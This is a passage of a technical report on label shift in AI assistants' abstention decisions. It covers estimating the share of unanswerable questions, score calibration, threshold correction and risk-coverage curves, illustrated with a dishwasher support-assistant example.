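Asai and Choi suggest that SQuAD's question-only accuracy was low because crowdworkers succeeded in making unanswerable questions look answerable. However, using the question's wording improved on the simple baseline by 12 to 14 points in all three datasets. The datasets differ more clearly in the last column, where the handwritten questions were much easier to judge. Part of that gap may be due to text length, since SQuAD has one paragraph per question while Natural Questions has an average of 131. The models also differed across the three datasets.

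The handwritten questions may be easier because they come in a few recognisable kinds. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites Yatskar's finding that many of SQuAD's unanswerable questions contain jumbled names, false premises or topic errors, or ask for missing information. Yatskar also found that these questions are generally easy to detect.

Sets of questions from real searches also differ from one another, so they aren't a safe substitute. Asai and Choi found that 2 to 14% of the unanswerable questions in five languages of TyDi QA were vague or malformed, compared with 38% in Natural Questions.

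Such differences can add errors even when the threshold has been corrected. With the bell curves from the dishwasher example, the best cutoff for a real share of 10% should give 16 needless abstentions and 51 invented answers per 1,000 questions. If customers' unanswerable questions are harder to recognise than the handwritten ones, with a mean score of 1.2 instead of 2.07, the assistant invents 82 answers at that cutoff. If instead customers' answerable questions differ, perhaps because of typos and missing details, and their mean score is 0.5 instead of 0, needless abstentions rise to 49.

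Correcting for label shift when something else has changed can be worse than not correcting at all. González and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews of books and electronics, by estimating the fraction of positive reviews in samples whose make-up they controlled. When that fraction changed by 50 percentage points and nothing else changed, a popular method that assumes label shift had an average error of less than 3 points, compared with about 16 for averaging the classifier's probabilities.

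In another test, the fraction stayed at 50%, but all the training reviews came from one product category and all the test reviews from the other. The label-shift method was now wrong by 11.5 or 20 points, depending on which category was used for training, while simple averaging was wrong by 5.5 or 6.5 points.

Many experiments on label shift can't reveal this problem. Iqbal and colleagues, for instance, created their shifts by resampling labelled test questions, which changes the share of each class but keeps the questions within each class the same. They point out that more than the class shares may change in real deployments.

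### Label shift within narrower types

Even if label shift fails overall, it may hold within narrower types of question. Questions about discontinued dishwashers may be more common in real use than in training, but the answerable and unanswerable ones may each look much as they did in training. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, formally defines this condition as "sparse joint shift". Ordinary label shift is the special case with only one type of question.

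Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, give a medical example that label-shift methods would miss. A disease affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the training data, but 10% and 50% in the new population. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30% both times. They show that each group then needs its own correction. For two classes, it amounts to:

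new odds = old odds × (new odds in the group / old odds in the group)

The same numbers could come from an assistant whose search tool has improved on common topics and got worse on rare ones. The unanswerable share of common-topic questions falls from 20% to 10%, so the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9 and the multiplier is 4/9. For rare-topic questions, the share rises from 40% to 50%, and the multiplier is 1.5. A common-topic question with an old score of 60% now has a 40% chance of being unanswerable, while a rare-topic question with an old score of 45% now has a 55% chance. With a threshold of 50%, both decisions should change, although the overall share hasn't.

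This approach works only if the assistant can identify the type before it knows whether the question is answerable. The assistant can usually identify a topic from the question itself, but often can't identify a false premise that way. A developer could instead treat each kind of unanswerable question as a separate class. González and colleagues note that a change affecting only some hidden subclasses becomes ordinary label shift once those subclasses have their own labels.

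However, dividing the questions into types doesn't make synthetic ones realistic. A crowdworker's false premise may still be easier to spot than a customer's. The division also creates smaller groups, which are harder to study. If 2% of real questions are unanswerable, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 unanswerable ones, or about four of each type if there are five equally common types.

### Checking the assumption

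Tasche notes that label shift and covariate shift are impossible to tell apart from unlabelled data alone. In the dishwasher company's training set, 60% of questions were about noise. Suppose the company's unlabelled logs show that this share has fallen to 52%. Both kinds of shift fit the logs perfectly, but label shift implies that 30% of customers' questions are unanswerable, while covariate shift implies 47%.

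Knowing what causes the questions can help a developer choose a model of the shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) recommends models of label shift when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. This condition holds when a customer asks the assistant because the manual didn't have the answer, but not when someone asks about the weather without having looked at the manual.

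Logs can at least show that something has changed. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared the mix of a model's predictions in windows of 50 inputs with its usual mix. This test caught 95 to 99% of changes in class frequencies that detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal representations missed. But other shifts can also alter the mix of predictions, so an alarm is a reason to label some questions before moving the threshold.

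With a labelled sample of customers' questions, the company can compare the model's scores with those from its original test, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, an unchanged model's outputs have the same distribution within each class. So t and the false abstention rate (f) should both match the original test, apart from chance. If f has risen from 15% to 25%, label shift doesn't hold. It is better to compare the whole distribution of scores than t and f alone, because the scores may have changed near a new threshold even if the rates at the old one haven't.

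*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) describes a formal test for this comparison. The test pools the training and real questions, marks where each came from, and measures how much the two sources differ within each class. It then shuffles the marks within each class many times, repeating the measurement after each shuffle. If the original difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the questions within the classes have probably changed. A change in the share alone rarely produces this result, because shuffling within a class keeps the number of questions from each source in that class the same.

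These checks work much better for the larger class. If 2% of real questions are unanswerable, a random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for an f of 15%, but about 16 points for a t of 85%. Labelling mistakes make this worse, since marking 2% of the answerable questions as unanswerable would roughly double the smaller class. The company could draw more of its sample from high-scoring questions, where unanswerable ones should be more common, and weight the results to correct for this. It would still need to include some low-scoring questions to find the unanswerable ones that the model misses.

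## Estimating the real share and correcting the threshold

If only the share of unanswerable questions has changed, an assumption called label shift, a developer can correct a model's scores with a single multiplication. Finding the real share is harder. Several methods estimate it from unlabelled questions, but labelling a few hundred randomly chosen questions often works better.

### When the real share is known

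Suppose the dishwasher assistant gives each question a score, its estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. (Getting such a score from a model that writes text is a separate problem.) The training share was 50%, and the company knows the real share is 10%.

Label shift leaves each question's likelihood ratio unchanged, so in Bayes' rule the company only has to replace the old share with the new one:

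new odds = old odds × (odds of the real share / odds of the training share)

A share of 50% has odds of 1, and a share of 10% has odds of 1/9. A score of 0.60 has odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Multiplying these by 1/9 gives odds of 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7, or 0.143.

The company can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. An old score of 0.90 means odds of 9, which become even odds after the correction. If both errors are equally bad, an assistant that used to abstain above 0.50 should therefore now abstain above 0.90. If an invented answer is three times as bad as a needless abstention, the threshold for corrected scores is 0.25, which corresponds to an old score of 0.75.

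| Old score (training share 50%) | Corrected for a real share of 10% | Corrected for a real share of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.143 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0.308 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.845 | 0.500 |

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a model that confuses the two kinds of question.

### Estimating the share from abstentions

The company's logs show how often the assistant abstains. That rate, a, combines correct abstentions on unanswerable questions with false ones on answerable questions:

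a = πt + (1 − π)f

Solving for the share gives

π = (a − f) / (t − f)

The assistant's true abstention rate (t) is 85% and its false abstention rate (f) is 15%. If it abstains on 22% of customers' questions, the estimated share of unanswerable questions is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 10%. This is the confusion-matrix method, named after the table of how often each class of question gets each decision. Epidemiologists call the same formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

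The estimate has a margin of error because the logs are only a sample. With n questions, the variance of the observed abstention rate is a(1 − a)/n. Dividing by t − f stretches any error in that rate by the same factor, so

standard error of π = √(a(1 − a)/n) / (t − f)

For 1,000 questions, this is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000) / 0.70, or about 1.9 percentage points, if t and f are known exactly. The 95% margin of error is about twice that. The standard error grows quickly as t approaches f, as the table shows for a real share of 10% and an f of 15%:

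| t | t − f | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70 points | 1.9 points |
| 60% | 45 points | 2.8 points |
| 35% | 20 points | 5.9 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 23 points |

If t equals f, the model abstains equally often whatever the share of unanswerable questions is, so its abstentions contain no information about the share. For example, the Mistral models that Joren and colleagues trained with an answer to every question never abstained. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the same problem with a language model that checks the work of automated transaction agents. In one test the checker flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the defect rate from its results.

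In practice, t and f are also estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the method to language models that grade other models' replies, and give a formula that includes this uncertainty. In this report's notation, with m₀ answerable and m₁ unanswerable labelled test questions, it is

variance of π = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

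If the company measured t and f on 250 questions of each kind, the standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.5 points. Unlimited logs would reduce it only to 2.9 points, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from f. Because 90% of customers' questions are answerable, a mistake in f affects many more questions than the same mistake in t. Testing 450 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones instead would lower the 2.9 points to 2.3.

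Small shares are especially hard to estimate. At a real share of 2%, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 questions is 1.7 points, even if t and f are known exactly. In about one sample in nine, the assistant would abstain on fewer than 15% of the questions, making the estimated share negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for MovieLens, a film dataset, fell below zero because one of the error rates in the formula came from only three labelled items.

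A rough estimate of the real share is often enough to set the threshold. With the bell curves from the dishwasher example, 15% of decisions are wrong at the 50% cutoff. If the company corrects for a share of 10% when the real share is 5%, 4.3% of decisions are wrong, compared with 3.9% at the best cutoff.

### More than two classes

The confusion-matrix method works for any number of classes, and Lipton and colleagues analyse its general form. Suppose the company wants separate shares for questions the manual doesn't cover and questions with a false premise. A labelled test shows how the assistant replies to each class:

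| Reply | Answerable | Not in the manual | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 85% | 15% | 25% |
| Tells the customer the manual doesn't cover it | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Corrects the premise | 5% | 10% | 60% |

The three kinds of reply make up 78.3%, 14.7% and 7.0% of the logged replies. Each row gives one equation. The first is 0.85 × (answerable share) + 0.15 × (share not in the manual) + 0.25 × (false-premise share) = 0.783. Solving the three equations gives shares of 90% answerable, 7% not in the manual and 3% false-premise.

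In matrix form, the shares are C⁻¹r, where C is the table and r is the list of reply frequencies. This requires C to have an inverse. If the assistant replied to false premises exactly as it replied to questions missing from the manual, two columns of C would be identical and we couldn't estimate their separate shares from the logs. Lipton and colleagues prove that the error can grow sharply as C gets closer to having no inverse. Their algorithm makes no correction when C is too close, and they suggest merging classes that the model can't tell apart.

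They also advise developers who know nothing about the real shares to collect equal numbers of training examples for each class. This is a good argument for the dishwasher company's 50% training share, provided the company corrects the threshold afterwards.

Lipton and colleagues correct the classifier by retraining it with each example weighted by the real share of its class divided by the training share. If half the training questions are unanswerable but the real share is 10%, unanswerable examples get a weight of 0.2 and answerable ones 1.8. Adjusting the scores of the existing classifier takes less computation than retraining. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) cite evidence that this kind of retraining works less well than expected in deep neural networks.

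### Estimating the share from the scores

Counting abstentions treats a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. If the company knew the real share and corrected every score for it, the average corrected score would match that share. Their method searches for a share with this property, using a general technique called expectation-maximisation (EM):

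1. Take the training share as the current guess.
2. Correct the original score of every logged question, using the current guess as the real share.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the training share is 50% and the logs contain five questions. In the first round, the guess equals the training share, so the scores don't change. Their average is 0.36. In the second round, the odds of the guess are 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.5625, so every question's original odds are multiplied by 0.5625:

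| Original score | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.835 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.360 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.123 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Average (the new guess) | 0.360 | 0.287 |

Further rounds bring the guess down to about 0.20. Five questions are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows why averaging the original scores isn't enough. Those scores are based on a share of 50%, so their average is too high.

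With the dishwasher assistant's bell curves, 1,000 questions and a real share of 10%, EM has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for counting abstentions. This assumes perfectly calibrated scores.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the EM estimate, 93.1% with the confusion-matrix estimate, and 94.0% with the true share.

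They also tested three medical datasets in which the true share was 20%. EM estimated 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%, while the confusion-matrix method estimated 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. This comparison is probably unfair to the confusion-matrix method, because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training data. Networks usually make fewer mistakes on examples they have seen, and an f that is too low makes the estimated share too high. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by using labelled data kept out of training.

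### Why the scores must be calibrated

EM treats each score as an exact measure of evidence. If half the training questions are unanswerable, it treats a score of 0.95 as meaning that questions with that score are 19 times as common among unanswerable questions as among answerable ones. That ratio is wrong if the model is overconfident.

Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.95 and 0.05. In a test with a 50% share, 80% of the questions with the high score are unanswerable, as are 20% of those with the low score. Calibrated scores would therefore be 0.80 and 0.20. When the real share falls to 10%, 26% of customers' questions get the high score. The result of EM depends on what the scores are:

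| High and low scores | Share that EM estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 (calibrated) | 10% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 (overconfident) | 23% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 (underconfident) | 0% |

The confusion-matrix method gives 10% in all three cases, because it only counts how many questions get the higher score.

Alexandari and colleagues found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. They measured the squared error in the estimated ratio of each category's new share to its old one. With the strongest shift and 8,000 photos, EM's median error was 0.0080 without calibration, compared with 0.0009 for a version of the confusion-matrix method that uses probabilities. Suitable calibration reduced EM's error to 0.0002.

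The kind of calibration mattered. Temperature scaling, a popular method, makes all scores more or less extreme by a single factor, and it reduced EM's error only to 0.0069. The successful method, bias-corrected temperature scaling, also adds an adjustment for each class. With two classes, this means fitting two numbers, b and c, on labelled questions kept out of training:

calibrated log-odds = b × original log-odds + c

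Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the average calibrated score on those questions as the training share, instead of the fraction that is unanswerable. Otherwise, if the scores are slightly too high on average, EM will report a change even when there is none. They also prove that the quantity EM maximises has no false peaks, where Saerens and colleagues had warned that the method might stop.

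On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a refined version of the confusion-matrix method had a somewhat lower error than calibrated EM when the shift was mild and the sample large.

Scores for language models' replies can be poorly calibrated. *HalluScan* (2026) compared ways to detect invented content in these replies. One method's scores ranked replies better than most of the others, but between 39% and 69% of the replies it scored from 0.05 to 0.20 contained invented content. A developer would have to recalibrate such scores before using EM.

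### Labelling a random sample

The company could instead estimate the share directly by having people check a random sample of customers' questions against the manual. With 500 labels and a real share of 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. With 500 labelled test questions, the confusion-matrix method would have a standard error of at least 2.3 points, even with unlimited logs.

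Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise for the same number of labels. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, it must be right on more than about 85.4% of each for the confusion-matrix method to be more precise at some share. The dishwasher assistant, at 85%, is just below this. At a share of 2%, the model would need to be right on about 98% of each kind.

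The difference is largest when unanswerable questions are rare. To get a standard error of half a percentage point at a share of 2%, the company needs to label about 800 customer questions. To match that by counting abstentions, it would have to measure f on about 10,000 labelled answerable questions. With the confusion-matrix method, however, the company can reuse its labelled test each month for as long as t and f stay the same, whereas a random sample describes only the period it came from.

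A company can also combine a labelled sample with its logs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study estimators of this form:

share = share in the sample + λ × (abstention rate in the logs − abstention rate in the sample)

Suppose 11% of the sampled questions are unanswerable, and the assistant abstained on 24% of the sample but only 22% of all questions. The sample probably contains slightly too many unanswerable questions. With these error rates, a real share of 10% and very large logs, the best value of λ is about 0.37, so the estimate becomes 11% − 0.37 × 2 points = 10.3%. With 500 labels, this correction reduces the standard error from 1.3 to 1.2 points. If the real share is 2%, the gain is negligible.

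Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as imperfect judges. They used human labels for 10% of the pairs, or about 40 to 50 in each comparison. The combined method's 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The confusion-matrix method's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to rule out almost any rate. The judges were weak, and their equivalent of t − f was between 14 and 46 points.

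The combined method needs a labelled sample from the same period as the logs. Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased when the share of unanswerable questions in the labelled data differs from the share in the logs, while the confusion-matrix method does not. The company therefore can't use its old test set, in which 50% of the questions are unanswerable, as the sample.

Labelling mistakes also matter when the share is small, but the company can correct for them with the same formula. Suppose reviewers mark 95% of unanswerable questions correctly and wrongly mark 2% of answerable ones as unanswerable. If they label 3.9% of the sample unanswerable, the real share is about (0.039 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 2%. The company would need to measure the reviewers' error rates, perhaps by asking an expert to recheck some of their labels.

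### Shares that change over time

The real share of unanswerable questions rarely stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues point out that estimating it over a longer period gives more data but includes older questions. Suppose the company gets 500 questions a day and the share suddenly rises from 2% to 10%. Five days later, an estimate from the last 30 days would average 3.3%, since most of those questions came before the change. An estimate from the last two days would average 10%, but with a standard error of 1.9 points. After 30 days at 10%, the 30-day estimate would also average 10%, with a standard error of 0.5 points.

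One compromise is to carry an estimate forward and update it as each batch arrives. *AdapTable* (2024) does this for models that classify rows of tables, assuming that neighbouring batches have similar shares. This works for gradual changes but not sudden ones.

Correcting for every small fluctuation can lower accuracy. When the share in the artificial data hadn't changed, Saerens and colleagues' correction reduced accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They recommend first testing whether the new share fits the logged scores significantly better than the old one. With two classes, a developer can take twice the logarithm of the ratio of the new share's likelihood to the old one's, and correct only if the result exceeds 3.84, which happens in about 5% of samples when the share hasn't changed. For the five scores in the earlier example the result is 0.9, so they aren't good evidence that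 the share has moved from 50%.

### Tests that combine correction with abstention

Shrikumar and colleagues combined EM with abstention, but their model abstains for a different reason. It classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Every review has a right answer, and the model abstains when its score does not clearly favor either class. For the dishwasher assistant, "unanswerable" is itself one of the two classes, so a score near 0.50 leaves it unclear whether to abstain, while a score of 0.99 is a strong reason to do so. The share that changes in the review task is that of positive reviews, not of unanswerable questions.

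They trained and calibrated the film-review model on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, then tested it on a set with twice as many negative ones. They did the same with photos of cats and dogs. The model could abstain on a fixed fraction of cases, and the method used its corrected probabilities to choose the cases whose removal should help most. The results below show how many positive cases the model caught when it was allowed to misclassify only 1% of the negative ones:

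| Test | No abstention | 30% abstention, uncorrected | 30% abstention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 35.7% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 33.2% | 56.2% | 61.4% |

With 15% abstention, the correction added only 2 to 3 points.

They also graded photos of retinas for diabetic eye disease, after changing the mix of grades. When the model abstained on 30% of the photos, the correction raised its agreement with the expert grades from 0.82 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The correction also raised agreement from 0.73 to 0.78 when the model graded every photo, so the gain came at least partly from better grading.

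The correction did not help every method. One older method searches the original data for the best abstention thresholds. On film reviews with 30% abstention, correcting the probabilities lowered its result from 69.8% to 58.7%. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this happened because its thresholds suited the mix in the original data. A developer who corrects an assistant's scores should check any threshold tuned on the uncorrected scores.

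No published study appears to have tested either correction on a language model's decision to abstain. The closest studies set the threshold directly. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used half of a test set to choose thresholds that would produce a target abstention rate, and the rate on the other half was within 1.2 points of the target on average. But the test set was split at random, so both halves had nearly the same share of unanswerable questions.

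*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) chose thresholds for multiple-choice questions from only 20 labelled examples, and those thresholds still did much better than never abstaining. That approach would fail if only 2% of questions were unanswerable, because two out of three samples of 20 would contain none.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a model on 50% unanswerable questions, test it on real questions with several lower shares, and compare how many mistakes it makes when the threshold is uncorrected, corrected using an estimated share, and corrected using the true share. The questions would need to be real, because resampling the original test would guarantee label shift.

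### When label shift does not hold

Both estimators assume that any change in the model's behaviour comes from a change in the share. If customers' answerable questions are harder to recognise than those in the test, the assistant abstains on more of them, which raises both estimates of the share of unanswerable questions.

Suppose the real share is 2%, but typos and missing details raise the average evidence score of answerable questions from 0 to 0.5 on the bell-curve scale. The assistant's f is now 29.6%, not 15%, and it abstains on 30.7% of all questions. The confusion-matrix method gives a share of (0.307 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 22%, which is eleven times too high. The table compares the resulting mistakes per 1,000 questions, if both errors are equally bad:

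| Share used to set the threshold | Needless abstentions | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 290 | 3 |
| 22% (estimated from abstentions) | 126 | 7 |
| 2% (the true share) | 8 | 16 |

The correction still helps, but much less than it would with the true share, which the company could have estimated by labelling a random sample. Unanswerable questions that are harder to recognise cause the opposite error, making the estimate too low. If t falls from 85% to 60% at a real share of 10%, the estimate is 6.4%. The company would then raise the threshold too far, even though the model is already missing more unanswerable questions than before.

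Lipton and colleagues suggest trying their correction even when label shift may not hold. They also describe a check that needs no new labels. The company reweights its labelled test questions to match the estimated share, then compares their scores with those of the logged questions. In the example with typos, a share of 22% implies that 12% of logged questions should score above 0.90, but only 6% do. With 1,000 questions, that gap is much too large to be chance.

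A close match would be weaker evidence, because covariate shift may fit the same logs equally well, as it did in the earlier example of questions about noise and error codes. In that example, labelling about 100 of the logged questions would usually be enough to tell whether covariate shift was the right explanation.

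## Risk-coverage curves when the share changes

Once the dishwasher company has set a threshold, it needs to know how many of the assistant's answers will be wrong. Researchers usually describe this with coverage, the fraction of questions the model answers, and risk, the fraction of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold usually lowers both, and a risk-coverage curve plots the trade-off. But the curve depends on the share of unanswerable questions, so a curve from the company's test may not hold for its customers' questions.

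### Building a curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a predictor, which has an answer for every input, paired with a rule for when to give that answer and when to withhold it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a rule that withholds the answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Varying the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve.

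Suppose a model answers ten questions, three of them unanswerable, and we rank its answers from most to least confident. Lowering the threshold lets through one more answer at a time:

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong (unanswerable question) | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
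| 6 | Right | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| 7 | Wrong (answerable question) | 70% | 2/7 = 28.6% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | Wrong (unanswerable question) | 90% | 3/9 = 33.3% |
| 10 | Wrong (unanswerable question) | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

The area under the curve is the average of the ten risks, which is 0.189. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage. A lower area is better, and the lowest possible with these ten answers is 0.113, which the model would get by ranking all six right answers first.

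Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the table, the mistake at rank 4 raises the risk at that rank and every later one, so it contributes 0.110 to the area, while the mistake at rank 10 contributes only 0.010. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions instead of by the answered ones, which changes the two contributions to 0.07 and 0.01. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, this change substantially altered the rankings on five of them.

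### Risk and coverage at different shares

Let e be the fraction of the model's answers to answerable questions that are wrong. As before, π is the share of unanswerable questions, t the true abstention rate and f the false abstention rate. The model answers a fraction 1 − t of the unanswerable questions, always wrongly, and a fraction 1 − f of the answerable ones. Therefore

coverage = π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)

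risk = [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)e] / coverage

The dishwasher assistant has t = 85% and f = 15%. Suppose it is right on 90% of the answerable questions it answers, so e = 10%. If 500 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, it answers 75 of them and 425 of the answerable ones, so coverage is 50%. All 75 answers to unanswerable questions count as errors, as do 42.5 of the other 425 on average, so risk is 117.5 / 500 = 23.5%. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, coverage is 78% and risk is 11.7%. At 2%, they are 83.6% and 10.3%.

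This is one point on the curve. With the bell curves from earlier sections, and e fixed at 10% for simplicity, other cutoffs give the following coverage and risk:

| Cutoff | Share 50% | Share 10% | Share 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (abstains readily) | 26% / 13.3% | 45% / 10.4% | 49% / 10.1% |
| 1.035 (the assistant's) | 50% / 23.5% | 78% / 11.7% | 83.6% / 10.3% |
| 2.10 | 75% / 41% | 94% / 14.9% | 97% / 10.9% |
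| Never abstains | 100% / 55% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 11.8% |

A larger share of unanswerable questions raises the whole risk-coverage curve, as well as changing the assistant's position along it. At 78% coverage, for instance, risk is 11.7% when the share is 10% and 43% when it is 50%. The curve rises because, at each cutoff, the assistant answers more unanswerable questions for every answerable one.

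There is also a limit that no model can beat. Only a fraction 1 − π of questions can have right answers, so

coverage × (1 − risk) ≤ 1 − π

At any coverage above 1 − π, some answers must therefore be wrong. Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer at least 90% of questions and to be wrong in at most 5% of its answers. The assistant must then answer at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all questions correctly, which is impossible if more than 14.5% are unanswerable.

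The area under the risk-coverage curve depends on the share of unanswerable questions, π, even for a perfect model. Such a model's risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − π, and 1 − (1 − π)/c at any higher coverage c. The area under that curve is π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π), which is 0.153 at a share of 50%, 0.005 at 10% and 0.0002 at 2%. An area of 0.15 is therefore about the best possible at a share of 50%, but poor at 10% or 2%.

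### Which measures depend on the share

The next table gives common measures for the dishwasher assistant, assuming label shift, where only the share changes. Accuracy here counts right answers and correct abstentions. F1 is the harmonic mean of abstention precision and t. The ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold varies, and the area under it is the probability that a random unanswerable question gets a higher abstention score than a random answerable one.

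| Measure | Share 50% | Share 10% | Share 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unaffected* | | | |
| t | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| f | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| *Affected* | | | |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 77.4% | 76.7% |
| Abstention precision | 85% | 38.6% | 10.4% |
| F1 | 85% | 53.1% | 18.5% |
| Risk at 78% coverage | 43% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

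As the share of unanswerable questions falls, the assistant looks much worse on F1 but better on the risk-coverage curve. The area that Traub and colleagues propose also changes with the share, falling from 0.18 to 0.06 and then 0.05.

Papers use the area under the ROC curve to measure two different things. In the table, it measures how well the score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Many papers instead use it to measure how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. This second area does depend on the share of unanswerable questions, because wrong answers include both answers to unanswerable questions and mistakes on answerable ones. If the assistant's score can't detect mistakes on answerable questions, the second area falls from 0.89 at a share of 50% to 0.73 at 10% and 0.57 at 2%, where most wrong answers are such mistakes.

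### How two models can swap places

Suppose the company is considering a second assistant, B. Like the first assistant, A, it abstains on 15% of answerable questions. B abstains on only 60% of unanswerable questions, compared with 85% for A, but it is right on 95% of the answerable questions it answers, compared with 90% for A.

| Share | A: coverage / risk | B: coverage / risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% / 23.5% | 62.5% / 35.4% |
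| 10% | 78% / 11.7% | 80.5% / 9.7% |
| 2% | 83.6% / 10.3% | 84.1% / 5.9% |

At shares of 10% and 2%, B answers more questions than A and a smaller fraction of its answers are wrong. At 50%, B still answers more questions, but its risk is much higher. Its higher coverage explains only part of the difference, because if the company loosened A's threshold until A also answered 62.5% of questions, A's risk would be about 32%, still below B's. The two assistants have equal risk at a share of about 16%. A company that chose between them on a balanced test would pick A, although B would serve its customers better.

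### Why a risk guarantee can fail

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the developer sets a maximum risk and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm ranks a set of labelled examples by the model's confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the wrong answers among those let through and calculates how high the true risk could plausibly be. For example, if none of 100 answers is wrong, the true risk is below 3% with 95% confidence. The search looks for the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping this upper bound within the limit.

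In a test on CIFAR-10 photos, the method used a network that was right 93.5% of the time. With a maximum risk of 2% and a failure probability of 0.1%, it answered for 84.7% of the test photos, and 1.5% of those answers were wrong. The proof assumes that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

A change in the share breaks that assumption. If the company guarantees a risk below 12% using a set of questions of which 10% are unanswerable, the assistant's threshold meets the guarantee with a risk of 11.7%. If the share then rises to 50%, the same threshold gives a risk of 23.5%. Labelling more of the old questions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the risk at the old share more precisely.

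Under label shift, a fall in the share doesn't break the guarantee, because the risk at a fixed threshold falls too. But the assistant may abstain unnecessarily. For example, a threshold that allows a risk of 23.5% at a share of 50% still makes the assistant withhold 16.4% of its answers at a share of 2%, where it could answer every question with a risk of 11.8%. A company that knows only a range for its real share could set the threshold for the top of the range, and the guarantee would also hold at every lower share.

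Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured such failures with three small language models on multiple-choice questions. They set a maximum risk of 10% and allowed a 5% chance of exceeding it. On school science questions, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of trials even when the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same, which they attribute to the small number of labelled questions. When they changed the mix, the threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

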